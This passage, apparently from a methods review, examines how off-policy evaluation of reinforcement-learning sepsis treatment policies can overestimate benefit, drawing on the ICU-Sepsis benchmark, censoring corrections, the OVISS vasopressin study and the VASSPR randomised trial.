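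Estimated mortality also rises when training gives more weight to predicting patients' recorded states accurately. Raising the weight of this state loss from 0.1 to 1 almost quadruples step-by-step mortality, to 10.02%.

Agreement is measured only on survivors, so the versions might recommend very different treatments for the patients who died. But those patients make up less than a tenth of the test set, so they cannot account for a difference of 58 points.

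Next-state models in general may depend little on treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) trained 81 models to predict changes in sepsis severity 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead, using hourly data on 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. It tested the models with the doses patients received, with all doses set to zero and with doses shuffled at random. Prediction errors differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations for SOFA and 0.05 for the other two severity scores. Models trained without information about future treatment did about as well as models that had it.

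Park and colleagues suggest that the doses clinicians choose may vary too little to cause measurable differences in outcome, or that their models had not learned to use the doses.

### The defence that the classifier is independent

Tamboli and colleagues write that the classifier gives PosNegDM no advantage because they trained it independently on the training set. They say they also used it to score the two baselines.

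DualSight learned to produce predictions that the classifier scores as good, even though the classifier was trained first and so cannot have learned to favour PosNegDM's predictions. Freezing the classifier makes this easier for DualSight, because the classifier's errors stay the same throughout training. Testing on held-out patients doesn't remove the advantage, because the network applies what it has learned about the classifier to new patients.

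Only PosNegDM was trained against the classifier that scores every method, so comparing its score with the baselines' is unfair. The ablation without the survival loss is the fairer comparison, and it shows no clear advantage over the baselines.

Other studies also reuse parts of their training in the evaluation, although less directly. *EHR-MPC* plans and scores treatments with two versions of one patient model. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) simulates patients with a learned model and scores them with the reward function used in training. It warns that the result can be optimistic where the policy leads to situations with little training data, and also reports three other estimators.

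### Why accurate models still overestimate chosen policies

The general problem is the winner's curse, which also inflates the values used in return-to-mortality curves. A policy that picks the treatments with the best predicted outcomes tends to pick ones whose outcomes are overestimated, and a model with the same errors will overestimate survival under that policy.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed ten years of papers in *Management Science*. It found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to choose a policy and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model to predict the new policy's outcomes, and 35 of the 53 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Sixteen were about healthcare. The usual defence was the model's accuracy, which 25 papers cited.

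Bastani and colleagues examine four defences:

- The model is accurate and well calibrated, and it changes little when trained on other samples.
- Past treatments were assigned at random, so there is no confounding.
- The type of model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship.
- The researchers split the sample, training one model to choose the policy and another, on different data, to evaluate it.

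They prove that a large overestimate is possible even when all four hold. The bias is the average of R(x, t) over the treatments the policy chooses, where R(x, t) is the predicted outcome of treatment t for patient x minus the true average outcome. Splitting the sample removes the random noise in R, because a second model makes different random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that every model of the same kind makes.

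The proof uses refugees and two locations, but the same argument applies to two treatments, A and B. Suppose a patient's outcome depends only on a health score x with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each extra point of x improves the outcome by 10 under either treatment. Almost all past patients received B.

A model that lets the effect of x depend on treatment has to learn two numbers, the effect of x under treatment A and the extra effect of x under B. The data on B show that the two add up to 10, but the few patients on A provide little information about how to divide the total. The correct values are 10 and 0. To keep their estimates stable, researchers often use ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared effects. The penalty is 100 for the correct values (10² + 0²) but only 50 for an even split (5² + 5²), and both fit the patients on B equally well. The model therefore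 learns roughly 5 and 5.

| Health score x | True outcome with A or B | Predicted with A | Predicted with B | Treatment the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −5 | −10 | A |
| +1 | +10 | +5 | +10 | B |

The resulting policy gives A to everyone with a below-average score. The model predicts that this will improve the average outcome by about 2 points over giving everyone B, but the true improvement is zero. The model is still highly accurate on past patients because nearly all of them received B, and its predictions for B are right. A second model trained on new patients would divide the effect in the same way and also predict the false gain.

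The bias disappears if enough patients received A, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can persist as the dataset grows if A becomes rarer at the same time. A similar situation arises in intensive care when clinicians rarely give a dose to a certain type of patient.

In another of their examples, the error comes from a model that is too simple, not from a rare treatment. Suppose the outcome rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose increases to 99% of the maximum, then falls back to 0 at the maximum. A straight line through the origin, fitted to patients who received random doses, explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. A policy that picks the dose with the highest predicted outcome would give the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5 but the true outcome is 0.

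### A simulation in which no policy can help

Bastani and colleagues also tested for the problem in a real application, refugee resettlement in the United States, where agencies assign refugees to cities. A 2018 study by Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed using predicted employment to choose the city. Published estimates of the gain in employment from this matching range from 22% to 75%.

The simulation copies the characteristics of the refugees and the sizes of 43 locations from the 2018 study. Each refugee's chance of finding a job is the average of a personal component and a location component, so a given location changes every refugee's chance by the same amount. Every assignment that fills all the locations therefore gives the same expected number of jobs. For example, suppose two refugees have personal components of 60% and 20%, and two locations have components of 50% and 10%. Sending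 the stronger candidate to the better location gives chances of 55% and 15%. The opposite assignment gives 35% and 35%, and both pairs add up to 70%.

The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 new refugees, and repeated the process 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, the estimated gain in employment was around 60%. The two other types of model they tried showed smaller false gains, but the researchers warn that the ranking of the models changes under other simulation settings.

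The researchers then evaluated each policy with models trained on resampled data. With a penalised logistic regression, the false gain was at least as large as before. With boosted trees, it was smaller but still large. With "honest" random forests, which use separate data to build each tree and to make its predictions, it nearly disappeared, but these forests produced sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation. Reweighting was correct on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful.

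Bastani and colleagues' simulation shows that the method would estimate a large gain even if refugee matching failed in practice, but they do not conclude that it does fail. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-evaluating the real assignments from the 2018 study. In their data, 33.7% of refugees found work. The original model estimated that matching would raise this by 13.2 percentage points. Reweighting gave a gain of 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and doubly robust estimation, which uses reweighted outcomes to correct a model, gave 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6).

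This is evidence that the model did not greatly overestimate the gain in that case. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models pull predictions towards the average and so may underestimate the benefit of the best matches. But the evidence is imprecise. Across ten combinations of data and method, the estimated gain ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points with reweighting and from 6.5 to 13.2 points with the model. Refugee matching is also an easier case than sepsis, because it involves one decision per person and the past assignments were close to random.

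### The case for model-based estimates

Reweighting is so imprecise with sepsis data that a biased model could still come closer to the truth. If 9.6% of patients die, a death rate estimated from 5,884 patients has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The standard error rises to about 5.9 points with 25 patients, the number whose treatment matched the learned policy of Gottesman and colleagues. A model that was off by 3 points would then usually give the better estimate.

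A model also gives an estimate for treatments that comparable patients never received, which reweighting cannot do because there are no outcomes to reweight. Such an estimate is an extrapolation, but clinicians can check it against what they know about the disease, and it can be a reason to run a trial.

The main counterargument is that readers can see when an estimate is imprecise but not when it is biased. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with medium-sized datasets, which are large enough to train a convincing model but too small for reweighting to reveal its errors. Their example is refugee matching, with roughly 30,000 records and 43 possible locations. The sepsis data are smaller, with 19,614 patients and 25 possible treatments at every step.

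### Separate evaluators

The obvious remedy is to grade the policy with a classifier that was not used to train it. According to Bastani and colleagues, the most effective way to split the data is into four separate samples: one to train a model for choosing the policy, one to choose the policy, one to train a model for evaluating it, and one to evaluate it. Splitting the PosNegDM cohort equally would leave about 4,900 patients and 470 deaths in each sample.

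A second classifier would not be enough to evaluate PosNegDM, because the survival loss also changed the next-state model. If DualSight predicts a healthy state for a dying patient, even a perfect classifier would label that state as survival. The evaluation also needs a next-state model that is trained on separate patients without the survival loss and takes the recommended treatment as an input.

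Even then, the two sets of models can share errors. In the earlier example of a hospital whose records omit severity, two classifiers trained on different patients would both wrongly favour treating no one. Two ridge regressions would both split the effect of the health score evenly.

*medR* (2026) separates training from evaluation differently, by basing its reward on the patient's physiology during treatment and using recorded deaths only to judge the result. The researchers argue that survival is a noisy signal, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good care. However, they judge their reward by whether patients with higher total rewards die less often, and that association mostly reflects how ill the patients were.

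### Staying close to practice and adding reweighting

A policy that stays close to clinicians' practice has less opportunity to exploit a model's errors. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* limits the search for this reason. R-LLMC's value model chooses from eight proposals per step, so a treatment with a 1% chance of being proposed on each try has at most an 8% probability in the final policy. But eightfold increases over ten steps can multiply the probability of a treatment sequence by about a billion, which helps explain R-LLMC's very small effective sample size.

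Closeness to practice does not make PosNegDM's estimated death rate reliable, because the survival loss acts on the predicted states.

Doubly robust estimation can correct a model's bias, but with sepsis data the correction often depends on very few patients. Researchers can design the policy so that reweighting works better. Bastani and colleagues describe algorithms that look for an improvement researchers can confirm from the data, instead of the largest predicted one, and others that combine similar treatments. Bansak and colleagues tried the second approach by merging every location that received fewer than 1% of refugees. For sepsis, the equivalent would be using fewer dose levels, which would make the recommendations less specific.

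A model and reweighting can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did in the example of hidden severity. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) used a sepsis simulator and hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the records. Both methods then rated a learned policy above the one that produced the data, although the learned policy was worse. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends treating agreement between estimators only as a diagnostic.

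Clinicians can also examine the predictions. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for patients for whom a sepsis model predicted surprisingly good outcomes, and compared the simulated course with what happened in hospital. They found that the model was biased towards predicting discharge, including for some patients still on vasopressors. PosNegDM's evaluation counts as survivors about 543 patients who died. Clinicians could compare these patients' predicted states with their records, and judge whether any change in fluids or vasopressors could explain the difference.

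## Estimates compared with outcomes that are known

Researchers can measure the error in an estimated death rate only when they know the true rate. In a simulator, they can find it for any policy by running that policy. They may also know it for a second policy that people actually followed, and they can learn it from a randomised trial for the treatments compared. These sources give progressively stronger evidence because each is closer to real patients than the last.

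### A sepsis benchmark built from records

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark turns MIMIC-III records into a fixed set of 713 patient states, with probabilities of moving from each state to the others under each of 25 treatments. A researcher can calculate exactly how many simulated patients survive under any policy. The result is exact only within the benchmark, because its probabilities are estimates.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* examines how much of the ICU-Sepsis benchmark comes from data. The benchmark estimates what follows a treatment only if clinicians gave it more than 20 times in that state. That covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, or 13%. For the rest, the benchmark assumes the patient's response. By default, a rarely given treatment works like the average of the common treatments in the same state. The software also offers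 a harsher rule, under which any rarely given treatment kills the patient.

The table shows the survival rates of five policies under both rules. BCQ is an algorithm that learns treatment values from records.

| Policy | Rare treatments always kill | Rare treatments work like the average common one | Highest survival the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that uses only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
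| BCQ, common treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, all treatments | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the default rule, random treatment does almost as well as clinicians. Under the harsher rule, it kills nearly everyone.

The last column can be calculated from the share of simulated patients who receive at least one rare treatment during their stay, which is 47.6% under the clinicians' policy. (A 5% chance at each step would give 49% over 13 steps.) Survival for the whole group is 41.6% if all of those patients die and 41.6 + 47.6 = 89.2% if they all survive.

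The researchers prove that the harsher rule gives the lowest survival rate consistent with the data. The default rule gives the highest, provided that rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones. One policy is certain to beat another within the benchmark if its lowest possible survival exceeds the other's highest. For example, the best policy that uses only common treatments is certain to beat unrestricted BCQ without any assumption, because its survival of 87.5% exceeds unrestricted BCQ's highest possible 83.8%. Restricted BCQ, at 80.3%, is certain to beat unrestricted BCQ only under the assumption about rare treatments, which lowers unrestricted BCQ's highest possible survival to 80.2%.

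The researchers trained policies with 20 methods on 50 simulated datasets and compared them in pairs. When at least one policy in a pair used rare treatments, the data alone settled only 6.6% of comparisons. Assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3%, but a hidden benefit of 9% or less of the largest the data allow was enough to overturn half of the added conclusions. Without the assumption, no policy was certain to beat clinicians or random treatment.

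The default rule also makes it impossible to test whether avoiding rare treatments helps. If each rare treatment in a policy is replaced with a random choice among the common treatments in that state, the policy's survival rate in the benchmark stays exactly the same. An algorithm therefore gains nothing by avoiding rare treatments, however dangerous they are in reality.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty about rare treatments. In the earlier example of hidden severity, clinicians gave and withheld treatment equally often, so both options would count as common. A benchmark built from those records would estimate survival at 90.5% for treating no one and 63.6% for treating everyone, with no interval around either figure, and would rank the harmful policy of treating no one first.

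### A simulator whose dynamics are exact

The researchers tested the ICU-Sepsis procedure on a sepsis simulator with 606 states and eight treatments, whose exact probabilities are in its published code. They built a benchmark from up to 10,000 simulated hospital stays and compared its ranking of the policies with the true ranking.

When they used the exact probabilities for common treatments, all 152,237 of the certain comparisons were correct. When they estimated those probabilities from the simulated stays, as one must with any real benchmark, about one in ten was wrong. They attribute these errors to estimation and to merging different patients into one state, not to the rule for rare treatments.

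ICU-Sepsis has the same weakness. A probability of 10% estimated from 21 patients has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and such errors accumulate over a stay. The researchers also made artificial problems in which rare treatments had a hidden benefit. Among pairs in which a policy used rare treatments, 13.2% of the conclusions that assumed no hidden benefit were wrong. The share fell to 0.2% when the researchers required conclusions to hold even if the hidden benefit were half the largest possible.

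The diabetes and refugee simulations described earlier also exposed estimates that were far too high, so a simulator can show that a method fails. Success in a simulator is weaker evidence, because its designers decide which complications to include. A simulator without hidden severity, for example, can't show whether a method would cope with it.

### When follow-up ends too early

Simulations can also isolate a single source of error. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, study the effect of censoring, which occurs when a patient's record stops before the outcome. For example, a patient whose record ends on day 10 was alive then, but nobody knows whether she was alive on day 28.

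If a researcher treats the end of a patient's record as death, estimated survival is too low. Let S be the true probability of surviving past a given day and G the probability that the record continues past that day. The share of patients recorded as alive is then S × G. If 70% of patients survive 28 days and 80% of records last that long, only 56% are recorded as alive on day 28, which is 14 percentage points too low. Reweighting patients by treatment doesn't correct this error, and an outcome model trained on the recorded times learns the same 56%. Adding patients reduces the random variation in the estimate but doesn't remove the error.

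The correction divides by G. For N patients with importance weights wᵢ, the estimated survival at time t is

V̂(π, t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢ × 1[Tᵢ > t] / Ĝ(t),

where Tᵢ is the time at which patient i's record ends, 1[Tᵢ > t] is 1 if the record goes beyond t and 0 if it does not, and Ĝ is the estimated chance of still being under observation. It can differ with the patient and the treatment. In the example, 560 of 1,000 patients are known to be alive, and 560/0.8 gives the correct 700.

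The correction increases the variance of the estimate. Each patient's contribution to the variance includes a term proportional to S/G − S², where S is the probability of survival and G is the probability that a record is complete. With survival at 70%, this expression is 0.21 if every record is complete, 0.39 if 80% are, and 0.91 if half are. Kubota and colleagues also derive a doubly robust version, which requires either the treatment probabilities or the outcome model to be correct. Both versions require a correct model of censoring.

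The estimators were tested on simulated data with known survival times, with 500 to 10,000 people, of whom 10% to 50% were censored. The corrected estimators, particularly the doubly robust one, were more accurate than standard ones that ignore censoring. However, the simulation involved only one decision per person, and the real data came from a Starbucks customer reward programme.

The correction also assumes that, among people with the same characteristics and treatment, the time at which the record ends is unrelated to survival. Hospital discharge violates this assumption because patients go home when they recover. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first ten days, 500 recover and go home on day 10, and 200 of the remaining 400 die by day 28. True 28-day survival is 70%, but the correction estimates 45% because it gives the 500 the same risk of death as the patients who stayed.

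Most sepsis studies avoid this error by counting everyone discharged alive as a survivor. That is correct in this example but overestimates survival whenever patients die at home. Linking hospital records to death registers is better than either approach because it removes most of the censoring.

### Testing a model on a second policy

Researchers can test an estimation method against known outcomes in a simulator, but the patients are artificial. Records from real patients allow a similar test if they cover two treatment policies. Researchers train a model on patients treated under one policy, use it to predict the death rate under the other, and compare the prediction with the actual rate.

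This is a stronger test than accuracy on held-out patients because it checks the effect of changing the treatment. Clinicians treated the held-out patients under the same policy as the training patients. In the hidden-severity example, the classifier's estimate for its own hospital was exactly right, at 22.95%. Suppose the researcher now applies it to three other hospitals, which treat the same kinds of patients differently.

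| Treatment at the second hospital | Classifier's prediction | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of mild and 80% of severe patients | 22.95% | 23.4% |
| Everyone | 36.4% | 22.0% |
| No one | 9.5% | 27.5% |

The problem doesn't show up at the first hospital, because its practice is too similar to the one that produced the training data, but it is immediately clear at the other two. Testing a model on a second policy is therefore demanding only if that policy differs from the first in the same way as the learned policy does. A model that passes on a policy that uses slightly more vasopressors may still fail on one that withholds them.

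In a version of this test, Raghu and colleagues (2018) found that the fitted model's error rose sharply when the two groups of sepsis patients differed in vasopressor use.

In some medical settings, it is easier to build a simulator from past records. Baek, Boutilier and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, worked with Keheala, a service in Kenya that helps tuberculosis patients keep taking their medication. Patients confirm by phone each day that they have taken it, and support staff call those who stop confirming. The researchers fitted a model to data from a pilot study, checked it on held-out data, and used it to simulate how patients would respond to different ways of choosing whom to call.

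The algorithm estimates each patient's future confirmations with and without a call, and picks the patients for whom the difference is largest. In the simulator, it got as many patients to confirm as Keheala's existing practice, with less than half as many calls. A simpler algorithm that looked only one day ahead saved 3 of the 26 daily calls, and did worse than existing practice when very few calls were available.

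Two features make the simulator more believable than one for sepsis. Each patient provides a new outcome every day, while a patient in intensive care provides a single survival outcome. Staff could reach only about one in eight of the patients eligible for a call, so many went without one for lack of time and not because of their condition, which leaves less room for confounding. In sepsis, clinicians rarely withhold vasopressors from a patient in shock for lack of time.

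The halving of calls is a model's prediction. Held-out data from the pilot cannot confirm it, because calls to those patients also followed the existing practice. Data from a second period, with patients chosen in a different way, could confirm it.

### A learned policy for starting vasopressin

The closest match between a learned policy and a randomised trial concerns vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Clinicians usually first treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but there is little trial evidence on when to add it.

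In the OVISS study (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, *JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to derive a policy for when to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and evaluated it mainly on 10,217 patients from MIMIC-IV, eICU, and 18 hospitals of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC).

Each stay was divided into one-hour steps, up to 120 hours after the onset of shock. At each step, the only choice was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival to discharge with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The table compares the policy's recommendations with what clinicians did in the three outside datasets.

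| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy differs from clinicians mainly in how many patients it treats. The median start times describe different groups of patients, since the policy's group includes many who never received vasopressin. In MIMIC-IV, the policy's median start was an hour later than the clinicians'.

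Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated by weighted importance sampling that the policy earned 31 more units of reward than the clinicians (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 California patients kept for validation, the gain was 15 units (interval −48 to 129). These units depend on the weights that the researchers gave to each part of the reward, so the gains can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

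The number of matching patients was also small. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. If the policy always recommends the same action in a given state, and the estimate uses only patients whose treatment matched the policy at every hour, it can include only those 338 and some of the 1,333 for whom the policy never recommended vasopressin.

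The second evaluation compared hours in which clinicians did what the policy recommended with hours in which they did not. It adjusted for patients' characteristics and weighted patients by the probability of the treatment they received. When the clinicians' decision matched the policy, the odds of death were 0.81 times the odds when it did not (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

When death is common, an odds ratio of 0.81 reflects a smaller effect than it may suggest. The usual conversion for common outcomes takes its square root, which gives a risk ratio of 0.90. In the three outside datasets, 4,147 patients (40.6%) died, so this risk ratio means about four fewer deaths per 100 patients. The policy would probably add less than this to existing care, because clinicians already agreed with it in some of those hours.

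OVISS compared care that matched the policy with care that did not, and it did not show that timing caused the difference in the odds of death. But CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, a news report for lung specialists, described the finding as a 19% decrease in the odds of death from earlier vasopressin, compared with usual care. In the article, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

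### How firm the association is

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their result more thoroughly than is usual in sepsis studies. The table shows several of their analyses of the odds of death.

| Analysis | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the policy, main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| UPMC patients, also adjusting for hospital and intensive care unit | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
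| Rewards further in the future count for less (γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99) | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Vasopressin for everyone two hours after the onset of shock | 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30) |

The result was also not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. These choices matter in the same way as the four-hour window in other sepsis research. A reward 120 hours away keeps 30% of its weight with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but 0.2% with γ = 0.95, so at the lower value, rewards more than a day or two away have little effect on the algorithm.

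They also calculated an E-value of 1.46, which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. A factor that made patients 46% more likely to receive care that matched the policy and about 32% less likely to die (a risk ratio of 1/1.46) could therefore account for the entire association. A ratio of about 1.27 would be enough for the interval to include no effect. The records lacked the source of infection and when surgeons or drugs brought it under control, and both could plausibly have an influence of that size.

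A secondary result is also reason for caution. Agreement with the policy reportedly lowered the odds of needing a kidney machine, with an odds ratio of 0.47 (interval 0.46 to 0.49). Across the three datasets, 1,923 patients received this treatment at some point, and with that many cases, chance alone would give an interval of at least about 0.43 to 0.51. The reported interval therefore looks too narrow, and an effect this large is hard to attribute to the timing of one drug.

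Trials of vasopressin gave some reason to expect a small benefit. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting such studies, cites a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. It calls the benefit in OVISS "above expectations" and advises caution. A risk ratio of 0.90 lies inside that interval, so the earlier trials neither supported nor excluded the OVISS estimate. The guide adds that a subgroup of one earlier trial and several observational studies suggest that timing and the choice of patients may matter.

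Gretchen Sacha and colleagues also looked at the timing of vasopressin in a 2025 observational study of large public databases. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a commentary on the study from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, concludes that the severity of shock drives outcomes more than any fixed time limit for starting the drug. The two analyses used similar records but led to different advice.

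### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

A randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2026 found that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes, according to *Septischer Schock* (2026), a news report in the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt. The trial is very probably VASSPR (Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic), because VASSPR studied the same question and the news report comes from Salt Lake City, where VASSPR's sponsor, Intermountain Health, is based.

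Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in VASSPR's *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, describe how it worked. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two strategies:

- Under the lower threshold, nurses started vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute.
- Under the higher threshold, they waited until it reached 0.4.

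A computer randomly chose which strategy each hospital used first. Every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock entered the trial and stayed on the strategy their hospital was using when treatment began. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days, and the researchers checked state and national death records for patients who had gone home. Checking these records avoids both the censoring problem and the practice of counting every discharged patient as a survivor.

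Hospitals switched strategies each month on a fixed schedule, so the severity of a patient's illness could not influence which strategy was used. Each hospital also served as its own comparison, since a hospital with sicker patients used both strategies on them equally often.

The researchers planned for 2,050 patients, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. This is a large effect, because some patients never need enough norepinephrine for the thresholds to matter. About 1,445 of the 2,050 would reach a dose of 0.1, and mortality in that group would have to fall by about 7.7 percentage points to lower overall mortality by 5.4 points.

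The odds ratio from OVISS implies a smaller effect. The protocol assumes that 40% of patients who reach a dose of 0.1 die under the higher threshold, and an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower this to about 35%. Averaged over all 2,050 patients, the fall is about 3.5 percentage points, which a trial of the planned size would detect slightly less than half the time. The trial may have been somewhat larger, because most hospitals enrolled patients for 14 months instead of the 12 assumed in the calculation. Even so, the absence of a significant difference is not enough to rule out a benefit of the size OVISS suggests, because the confidence interval must also be narrow enough to exclude it.

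The kidney result is easier to test. If earlier vasopressin halved the odds of needing a kidney machine, a trial of about 2,000 patients should have shown it. VASSPR's main secondary outcome was the number of days alive without a kidney machine.

### How far the trial tests the learned policy

The trial tested whether vasopressin should start at a low or a high dose of norepinephrine. It did not test the OVISS policy, which also uses the time since shock began, the SOFA score and lactate.

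The trial's higher threshold, 0.4, is close to 0.37, the median dose at which clinicians in the OVISS data started vasopressin. Its lower threshold is below the policy's median of 0.20. The trial therefore covers the broad change that the policy recommends, from later to earlier treatment. But a quarter of the policy's recommended starts came at doses of 0.08 or less, before either strategy in the trial would begin, and another quarter came at 0.45 or more, after both would have begun.

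A policy can also help even if earlier treatment makes no difference on average. Suppose earlier vasopressin prevents 25 deaths in one group of 500 patients and causes 25 in another. A trial comparing earlier with later treatment in all 1,000 patients would show no benefit. A policy that could distinguish the groups and treat only the first one early would prevent 25 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with treating everyone late.

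This defence is weaker for OVISS than for a more selective policy. OVISS recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, so any advantage has to come mainly from choosing the right hour. The finding held only for some step lengths and rewards, which weakens the case for a benefit that depends on precise timing.

The OVISS records also contain a comparison closer to the trial. As a check for bias, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the association between death and starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient. They expected no association and found none, with an odds ratio of 1.10. The trial's result agrees with this estimate and is evidence against the claim that earlier vasopressin saves lives, which is how some readers understood OVISS. It leaves open whether the full policy would help.

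A direct test would assign some hospitals, or some months, to the policy and others to usual care. By the calculation behind the VASSPR protocol, detecting a fall of 3.5 points with 80% probability would take about 4,900 patients, and detecting a fall of 2 points about 15,000. Estimates from past records can help researchers choose how large an effect to plan for.

### Recommending a treatment and delivering it

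Off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen if patients received every treatment the policy recommends. In a hospital, clinicians receive a recommendation and then decide what to do, so the death rate can differ from the one that would result if they always followed the policy.

VASSPR measured the effect of recommending a vasopressin strategy. Clinicians could start vasopressin at another dose or leave it out, and the researchers analysed every patient by assigned strategy. The effect of a recommendation is what matters to a hospital adopting a guideline. But if clinicians often ignore the assigned threshold, the two groups receive similar care and any real benefit of the treatment looks smaller. For example, if following the advice lowers deaths by 5 percentage points but the advice changes treatment for only 60% of patients, the trial would find a reduction of about 3 points.

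This simple scaling assumes that clinicians ignore the advice at random, which they probably do not. If they mostly reject recommendations that would have harmed the patient, outcomes could be better than if they always followed the policy. If they reject advice mainly for the sickest patients, and those patients would have benefited most, outcomes could be much worse. Past records contain no information about this, because the clinicians in them had not seen the policy's advice.

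The way hospitals present a recommendation also matters. In VASSPR, the standard order set for sepsis included a vasopressin order with the threshold written into it. If a clinician ordered other vasopressors for septic shock without vasopressin, an alert could offer to add it. Nurses then started the drug when the dose reached the threshold, without a new decision. An algorithm that updates its advice every hour would need much more attention from staff, and clinicians might follow it less often. A trial of such an algorithm therefore tests the software, the hospital's routines and the policy together.

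### Trial records as a test for later estimates

Data from a trial like VASSPR can also be reused to test an outcome model, because the trial recorded two known policies in the same hospitals. A researcher could train the model on the months with the higher threshold, use it to predict deaths under the lower threshold, and compare the prediction with the deaths that occurred. This would be a better version of the second-policy test described above, because the order of the strategies was random, so differences between the patients should be small.

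The comparison would still be imprecise. With about 1,000 patients per strategy and a death rate near 33%, the difference between the two death rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a false prediction of a 10-point fall, but not to distinguish a correct prediction of a 1-point fall from an incorrect prediction of a 3-point fall. Many of the gains that sepsis studies report for learned policies are large enough to check this way. WD3QNE's estimated fall from 16.7% to 2.2% is an extreme case.

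The trial's records could also help evaluate new policies for starting vasopressin. For patients whose norepinephrine dose is between 0.1 and 0.4, the assigned strategy largely determines whether they receive vasopressin, and each strategy applied about half the time. Researchers would know the probability of treatment from the trial's design and would not have to estimate it from clinicians' habits. They could average the outcomes of patients whose assigned treatment matched the new policy, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for ordinary trials.

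This works only for decisions the trial varied. VASSPR left fluids, steroids and the choice of first vasopressor to clinicians, so confounding can still affect estimates of those treatments. The trial also provides little evidence about vasopressin at doses below 0.1, where neither strategy called for it. Evaluating a policy that recommends it there, as OVISS often does, would require either a new trial or the same assumptions as before.
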